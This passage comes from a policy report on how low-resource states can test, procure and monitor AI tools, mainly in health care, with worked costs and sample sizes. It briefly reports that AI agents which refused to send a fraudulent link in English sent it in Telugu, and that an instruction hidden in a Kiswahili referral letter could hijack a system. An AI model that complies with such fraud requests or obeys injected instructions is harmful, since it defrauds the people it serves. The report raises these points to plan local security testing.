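| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Overturned an earlier ruling against TÜV and cleared it |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act when there are signs of a fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence, in a second case | Held TÜV liable |
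| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, in the second case | Upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault, but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon |

The 2023 ruling left damages open because the appeal court had contradicted itself. The appeal court had made TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted the clue in November 2004. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) describes two further rulings from 2024, in which the Cour de cassation again held that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have exposed the fault.

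TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company argues that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the implants, and notes that criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. The EU court's ruling supports part of this defence, since a certifier does not guarantee every product. But a certifier can be liable for ignoring warning signs, under detailed conditions that the court left to national law. Courts in different countries could therefore reach different results on similar facts, as Taylor Wessing (2017) observed.

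A certifier's liability is therefore a poor substitute for an importing country's own checks. The damages were still unsettled 13 years after the fraud came to light. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court also rejected claims from 6,205 women, almost a third, because their documents did not prove that they had received the model TÜV certified. It admitted claims from 13,456. A patient harmed by an AI tool could face the same difficulty if the clinic had not recorded which version of the model produced the advice.

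### Who regulates devices, and what happens when software changes?

A reliable count of the countries that regulate medical devices is hard to find. The WHO estimates that 70% of countries have weak or inadequate regulatory systems, but that figure covers health products as a whole, and a country can have a capable medicines regulator but little control over devices. The WHO evidently expects gaps, since its draft specification for tuberculosis software seeking prequalification tells manufacturers to have a system for handling feedback even in countries with no rules on this (WHO, 2024).

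The same draft treats the software version as part of the product's identity. A manufacturer has to list its versions, explain what changed in each and why, and show which version each study tested. If it relies on a study of an older version, it has to explain why the results still hold. The manufacturer also has to recommend a threshold, say whether different populations need different ones, and submit a plan for keeping the software safe after release. The draft leaves it to health ministries to decide whether the software improves care in a particular country.

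Collecting new evidence for every version would require large, lengthy studies. The draft recommends more than 15,350 participants for a screening study where 2% of people have tuberculosis, and more than 3,100 for a study of patients already suspected of having it, where 10% do. Either study would include roughly 310 people with the disease, and the Manila team took about eight months to find that many.

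Testers can avoid much of this work by keeping a library of X-rays with known results and running each new version on the same images. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) built one from a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. Their paper, *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tests versions of a South Korean product that no one had compared independently before. The X-rays in the library have to come from patients like those the clinic sees, and from similar X-ray machines.

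The FDA approves some updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA listed final guidance on such plans for medical devices among its priorities for fiscal 2026. The WHO's draft recommends that makers of tuberculosis software consider an earlier FDA draft on plans for AI.

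This saves work for the regulator and brings improvements to patients sooner, but only if the plan measures the right thing. If a plan had required CAD4TB's AUC not to fall, version 7 would have passed, since its AUC was slightly higher than version 6's. But a clinic that kept its threshold at 40 would have missed 33 in every 100 of the people it was trying to find, up from 11. A useful plan would also have to test the new version at the thresholds clinics use, and require the manufacturer to tell each clinic to recalibrate before the update arrives.

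## What could a state with few evaluators do?

A small medicines regulator can rely on another authority's report, but a body overseeing AI can copy only part of this approach. A medicine has a fixed composition and a narrow use, and its maker must obtain a licence before selling it, while usually none of this is true of a frontier model.

### How far does the comparison with medicines hold?

A laboratory can test whether a shipment of medicine matches the product that a foreign regulator assessed, but a ministry cannot inspect a hosted model directly. It can instead ask for a dated version, log the version name for each answer and rerun a fixed set of questions every week. A sudden change in the answers suggests that the model or its filters have changed, but similar answers do not prove that they are the same. An open-weight model is easier to identify because staff can compute a checksum,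 a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the checksum of the file that a foreign institute tested.

A frontier model will attempt almost any request, so a general approval of the model would mean little. The ministry can limit its use, much as a drug licence names a condition and a dose, by approving one configuration: the model version, the instructions, the surrounding software, the task and the staff who may use it. Approval for checking clinicians' notes would then not cover answering patients' questions, even if the same model could do both.

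Drug companies show regulators their full files because most countries ban the sale of unlicensed medicines. Few countries require a licence for a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can enter the market without showing a health ministry anything. A government can still set conditions for AI use in its own clinics and courts, but it has much less control over a nurse who uses a chatbot on a private phone.

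Medicines also change more slowly than AI models. Licensing a medicine takes about five months even when the regulator uses reports produced elsewhere, while some models are on general release for only two months. An importing state therefore cannot review every version as it would a drug, but it can examine the supplier and the local system thoroughly once and give each new version a shorter test.

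The basic steps of reliance still work despite these differences. A ministry can read someone else's reasoning, confirm that it is getting the same product, make its own decision and monitor the results. But it can be much less confident than a drug regulator that the findings apply locally. A drug that blocks HIV in European patients will usually block it in Zambian ones, but two agents that refused to send a fraudulent link in English sent it in Telugu.

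A reference authority for AI would need credible tests to start with. Adan and colleagues use AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which asks for enough access, computing power and time, and for freedom to choose methods and present results. If other states are to rely on the authority year after year, it also needs arrangements that medicines regulators already have:

| Need | Medicines | AI |
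|---|---|---|
| A right to the evidence | Companies must supply it to get a licence | The EU can demand access; most institutes need the developer's consent |
| Full reports for states that rely on them | The WHO passes them on in confidence | Institutes publish selected results |
| Notice of changes | Companies submit changes for approval | Developers announce retirements, sometimes two weeks ahead |
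| An outside check on the authority | The WHO rates regulators | No equivalent rating |
| Experts from the countries that rely on it | They can join some European assessments | They join joint exercises, but rarely control the scoring |

The European Commission comes closest in legal power, though importing states outside the EU have no right to the incident reports it receives. Australia could become another candidate. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans to introduce standards in parliament in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models. An importing state would be safer relying on more than one authority, because a single government can interrupt access to results, as Washington's request to keep new models from British testers showed.

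### What to borrow and what to check at home

Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks need rare specialists and sometimes secret information, and most of the results matter equally in Nairobi and London. A tester in London is unlikely to know whether a reply follows Kenya's current malaria guideline. A state with few evaluators can therefore divide the work like this:

| Subject | Main source of evidence | Work left for the state | When to repeat it |
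|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Foreign institutes and independent testers | Check which version they tested | New model |
| Security | Foreign institutes and the developer | Try known attacks on the local system, in local languages | New model or software |
| Language | Local staff and neighbouring countries | Mark real requests in every language the service uses | New model or instructions |
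| Law and clinical guidelines | Local experts | Test cases where local and foreign rules differ | New model or rule |
| Population | Local records | Measure base rates and errors by group | New region, or a seasonal change in disease |
| Workflow | Clinics, courts and offices | Record delays, lost connections and ignored alerts | New site or software |
| Complaints | The people affected | Trace each complaint to a version and a decision | Continuously |

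Security testing needs both foreign and local work. A foreign institute can show which attacks work against a model, but the software around the model may add weaknesses. An instruction hidden in a Kiswahili referral letter may also succeed where an English one fails.

The ministry also has to know which AI tools it is running. The blog morganfairless describes a survey of 44 AI programmes for community health workers, in which even the underlying model was often hard to identify. A register of each tool's supplier, version, task and sites costs little. Without one, officials cannot tell which clinics a foreign institute's warning applies to. Southeast Asian governments have asked the OECD for help deciding which steps to take first, and a register is a sensible place to start.

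### A health ministry's first year

Suppose a health ministry wants a tool that checks clinicians' notes in 200 public clinics. The ministry has an engineer who can run tests, six clinicians who can each spare ten hours a week, and an official authorized to switch the tool off.

The engineer draws 1,800 recent visits at random from the clinics, removes the patients' names and runs the notes through the exact configuration on offer. A sample of this size is enough to measure an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point. Two of the six clinicians mark each case and spend five minutes each on it, so the marking takes 1,800 × 2 × 5 = 18,000 minutes, or 300 hours. The six finish in five weeks. The model fees come to $72 at the Nairobi trial's rate of 4 cents per patient.

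The clinicians first have to agree on what counts as an error, since doctors who rated the same notes in Penda's 2025 study often disagreed. All six can mark the same 50 cases, discuss their differences and rewrite the marking guide, which takes 25 hours.

The ministry publishes its pass mark before the test. It might allow 90 wrong answers in 1,800 (5%), which would put the true error rate at no more than about 6%. If it also rejected any tool that gave even one dangerous answer, a tool that gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases would fail about five times out of six. A panel could instead review each dangerous answer and decide whether new instructions would prevent it and whether a clinician would probably notice it. If the cases are split evenly between two languages, the result for each language is accurate only to about 1.4 percentage points.

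Next, the tool runs silently for a few weeks in ten clinics, so the engineer can find lost connections and needless alerts before any clinician sees the advice.

When the supplier replaces the model, the engineer reruns the same cases. The clinicians first mark 300 of the answers, which takes 50 hours, or less than a week for the team. If they find no serious failure, the ministry can switch to the new version within a two-week notice period, and the clinicians can mark the other 1,500 afterwards. The ministry withholds a third of the cases from the local software firm so that the firm cannot tailor its instructions to them, and adds cases when a guideline changes.

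*Monitoring.* Each month, two clinicians mark 100 randomly chosen visits, including some with no alert. If 5% of answers are normally wrong, they should find about five errors. The ministry sets the limit at ten. If the error rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would produce 11 or more errors in a month about once every seven years. If the rate rose to 15%, the first month's sample would have about a 90% chance of exceeding the limit. If it rose to 10%, the ministry would have about an 80% chance of noticing within three months.

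The ministry pauses the tool if the monthly sample exceeds the limit, if the logs contain an untested version, or if reviewers link a death or serious injury to the tool's advice. The official can order the pause on the same day, without the supplier's agreement. Clinics resume using it only after the team has found the cause and the corrected version has passed the 300-case test.

| Work in the first year | Clinicians' hours |
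|---|---|
| Agreeing on the marking guide | 25 |
| First test | 300 |
| Full tests of two new versions | 600 |
| Twelve monthly samples | 200 |
| Total | 1,125 |

This is a little under two-thirds of a full-time post, not counting the engineer or the time to settle disagreements and investigate complaints. Fifty such tools would need about 31 posts. A ministry with a small team would have to reserve the full programme for tools that influence treatment, and might check only 50 cases for a tool that drafts appointment letters.

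### What to put in a contract

This plan fails if the supplier can change the model overnight or forbid testing. Where no law prevents that, a contract might. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries at about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13% of GDP. AI is a small but probably growing part of that. A ministry could ask for four clauses:

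| Clause | What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A named version, and 90 days in which the old and new ones both run | Google gave 14 days' notice for one model |
| Test access | A test copy identical to the live system, and the right to publish results | A supplier could close the account of a critical tester |
| Incident notice | A report within days of any fault that could affect the service | Philadelphia's police waited 81 days |
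| Exit | Records, instructions and logs in a usable format, and help during the move | Staff and software can become tied to one supplier |

The clauses take lawyers' time and may raise the price. There is little public evidence on how often suppliers accept them or whether they comply. A small buyer also has little bargaining power. StateScoop reports that the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit, interviewed more than 50 procurement experts and found that off-the-shelf products dominate, such as the chatbots that come with Google's or Microsoft's office software. A ministry that gets a chatbot with its office software has probably accepted the supplier's standard terms.

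Several ministries could negotiate together, or a single ministry could seek stronger terms from the local firm that builds the tool. The firm can promise to pass on every notice within a day, store the logs in the country and keep a second model tested and ready, though it cannot guarantee that OpenAI will keep a model available.

The Center for Global Development notes that many existing guides to buying AI are more than five years old and were designed for rich countries. It distinguishes buying a finished product from paying a firm to build one. A ministry can test a finished product before signing a contract, and when a firm has yet to build the product, the ministry could hold back part of the payment until the system passes its tests.

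The center also asks whether contracts based on benchmarks would make it easier to change supplier. The health ministry's 1,800 cases could serve as such a benchmark, because any firm whose system passed could take over the work. The center itself worries that benchmarks may change too quickly. Firms might also learn to pass the test without improving the service, so the ministry would need to keep some of the cases secret.

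### Making evaluation a condition of funding

Donors can pay for studies that a ministry cannot afford. The need is large. Only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to ICTworks. In February 2026 the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $60 million to locally led evaluations in such countries (Gates Foundation, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI*, 2026).

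Evidence for AI in Health's *Request for Proposals* (2026) shows what field evidence costs. The programme offered up to $1 million for a 3- to 12-month study of how a tool works in routine care, and up to $3 million for a 12- to 24-month study of its effects. Institutions in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia had to lead the work, and organisations there had to receive at least 80% of the money. These rules should build more local skill than a visiting foreign auditor would.

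But $60 million pays for only 20 of the larger studies at the maximum price. Applying is voluntary, so the developers of weak tools can stay away. The call excluded stand-alone chatbots and tools that patients use directly. No further calls are planned, according to Evidence for AI in Health's *Research Projects*. A two-year study may also outlast the model it tests.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to build evaluation into every grant, so that weak tools are evaluated too. Each grant would pay for an independent evaluation, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people. Before anyone knew the results, the parties would agree to publish them. Funders would measure effects on people, add AI risks to the checks they already make, and prefer test materials that work with any company's model. The same terms could go into a loan or a government contract.

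Some evidence suggests that compliance with rules improves when funding depends on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that compliance with rules on public access to research passed 80% once funders tied it to grant payments. A developer could still commission a superficial test to satisfy a funder, so funders could use the Center for Global Development's evaluation playbook to define what they will accept. The World Bank's environmental and social framework, which changed how borrowers assess infrastructure projects, does not mention AI.

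### Short assessments of the design

A ministry can find some faults before it pays for a large test. Eticas staff looked at bias, privacy, reliability, governance and misuse in their 13 assessments for Germany's development agency. They examined documents, code and data, then questioned the developers together with local experts.

For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing men and women better in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release. For a Rwandan landslide-warning system, they recommended adding data on population and construction, because the danger changes as people build in new places. These changes are cheaper to make before a system is in use.

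Galdon Clavell and Magaard call this work inexpensive but give no prices. The method and templates are public, so other teams do not need to develop their own. The assessments found significant risks in every system, which suggests they are useful but does not by itself help a ministry choose between two products. It is also unclear how many of the faults developers fixed. The assessments are best suited to deciding what to change and what to test. They cannot replace the 1,800 cases, because they do not measure how often a system is wrong in use.

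### Sharing testers with other countries

Neighbouring countries often share a language, so they could share test cases. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could build one set in Kiswahili and each add its own guidelines. Segun and colleagues propose cooperation across the continent, with an African AI safety institute, test sets for more than 25 African languages and an annual forum at the African Union. Existing AI safety institutes have an average budget of $10 million, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. Split equally among the African Union's 55 members, a budget of that size would cost each about $180,000.

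Such an institute could take years to help anyone. The African Medicines Agency opened six years after the African Union adopted the treaty creating it. A shared test set needs no treaty, so universities and ministries could start building one now and hand it over if an institute opens.

Singapore offers AI Verify, a voluntary set of testing tools. Singapore's foreign minister told the United Nations in September that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). In November, Australia announced a digital package with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that includes work on AI safety standards, though The Queenslander reports that the prime minister gave few details about funding or implementation. Common standards would help a ministry in Laos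 compare two suppliers' reports, but the ministry would still need people to mark the answers in Lao.

Joint exercises could build more lasting skill if every participant ran models itself. Adan and colleagues list conditions that outsiders can check, and apply them to Kenya's part in the agent exercise:

| Condition | Kenya's position |
|---|---|
| Leads at least one type of harm, including the scoring | Partly met |
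| Has direct access to models and computing power | Not met |
| Has written terms that last several years | Not shown in public records |
| Tests local risks, with automated judges checked in each language | Partly met |
| May publish separately and keep the test materials | Partly met |

Kenya could have direct access to models without making results harder to compare between countries. The lead institute could run the shared tests under identical settings, while Kenya reran its ten fraud tasks, which take little computing power, each time a developer released a new model. Wider access is practical, since several members ran models in the agent exercise without leading it. Direct access would give Kenya current evidence about fraud, but it would not show whether a particular clinic's tool works.

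### Rolling out a tool by lottery

A ministry can rarely train staff at every clinic in the same month. If it draws lots to decide the order, the clinics still waiting become a comparison group at little additional cost. The main expense is collecting the same information from both groups.

Several projects funded by Evidence for AI in Health use random assignment. One in the Indian states of Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh assigns groups of health workers, not individuals. One in Malawi compares standard software for childhood pneumonia with a version that includes AI. In an Ethiopian study, health facilities alternate between working with and without an AI tool, so researchers can compare each facility with itself. But clinicians may keep good habits after the tool is switched off, as may have happened in Nairobi, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

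The health ministry could begin with 40 of its 200 clinics and add 60 after two months if the monthly samples stay within the limit. The other 100 would wait until month six. This would show fairly quickly any large changes in prescribing errors, referrals or waiting times.

A study of 400 patients at each of 200 clinics would probably not settle whether the AI made patients healthier, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. Even if the resemblance were slight (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), the 80,000 patients would provide only as much information as about 16,000 unrelated patients, or 80,000 / (1 + 399 × 0.01). Researchers would need roughly 40,000 unrelated patients to detect five fewer treatment failures per 1,000. Several countries could pool their results if they used the same version of the AI and measured the same outcomes.

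### The harm done by waiting

Where clinicians and judges are scarce, delay also harms people. Penda's clinics average 25,000 visits each a year. If the 200 public clinics are as busy, they handle 5 million visits a year. The Nairobi trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right and applies to the public clinics, the tool would prevent about 480 failures a week. A six-month delay would then mean 12,500 preventable failures, which no regulator would record as the result of its caution.

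Testing takes clinicians away from patients. The 300 hours of marking take as much time as almost 1,400 consultations at 13 minutes each. Many judges already use AI for work, so delaying official tools does not keep it out of public services. If a government bans these tools until it has tested them, some staff will use private accounts instead, and the government will have no logs of that use to examine.

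These are good reasons to test quickly, but the benefit is uncertain. Over six months, the trial's plausible range implies that the tool could prevent as many as 32,500 treatment failures or cause as many as 2,500. A tool can also take up clinicians' scarce time. In Penda's 2025 study, the median consultation was 3.4 minutes longer with AI Consult. If every visit in the 200 clinics grew by that much, clinicians would need another 283,000 hours a year, about 250 times as many as the ministry's whole testing programme requires. Clinics without spare staff would see about a fifth fewer patients, and the people who went untreated would not appear in a count of treatment failures.

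Staged use addresses part of the problem. On the trial's best estimate, waiting for the five-week test would result in about 2,400 preventable failures. If six clinicians worked on the test full-time, they would finish in little more than a week, and the number of failures would fall to about 600. After the test, staged use lets some patients benefit while the ministry learns whether the tool slows its clinics down. If the ministry can train only 100 clinics in the first six months, choosing them by lottery adds no overall delay.

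However, it also determines which clinics wait, and the last ones may have the fewest staff. The ministry can give remote clinics a better chance of an early place and account for this in the analysis. Patients at the first clinics face a different risk, because 1,800 cases are too few to reveal very rare harms.

The argument for starting early is stronger when someone can notice and correct a mistake. A clinician can reject a bad alert, and a patient who gets worse may return, whereas a person who wrongly loses a court case or a pension may never learn why. If the estimate for Pakistan's courts is right, a six-month delay would leave about 900 more cases open in the median district. But nobody has yet checked the faster decisions against complete files to see whether they are sound. A court could start with tasks that staff can check against a source document, such as headnotes, and delay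 tools that suggest who should win.

Some states cannot spare even one engineer and six clinicians. They could adopt a neighbour's tested configuration unchanged, in a language both countries use, and begin with a few clinics. That would save most of the work, but someone would still have to check the configuration against the national guidelines and have the authority to turn it off.
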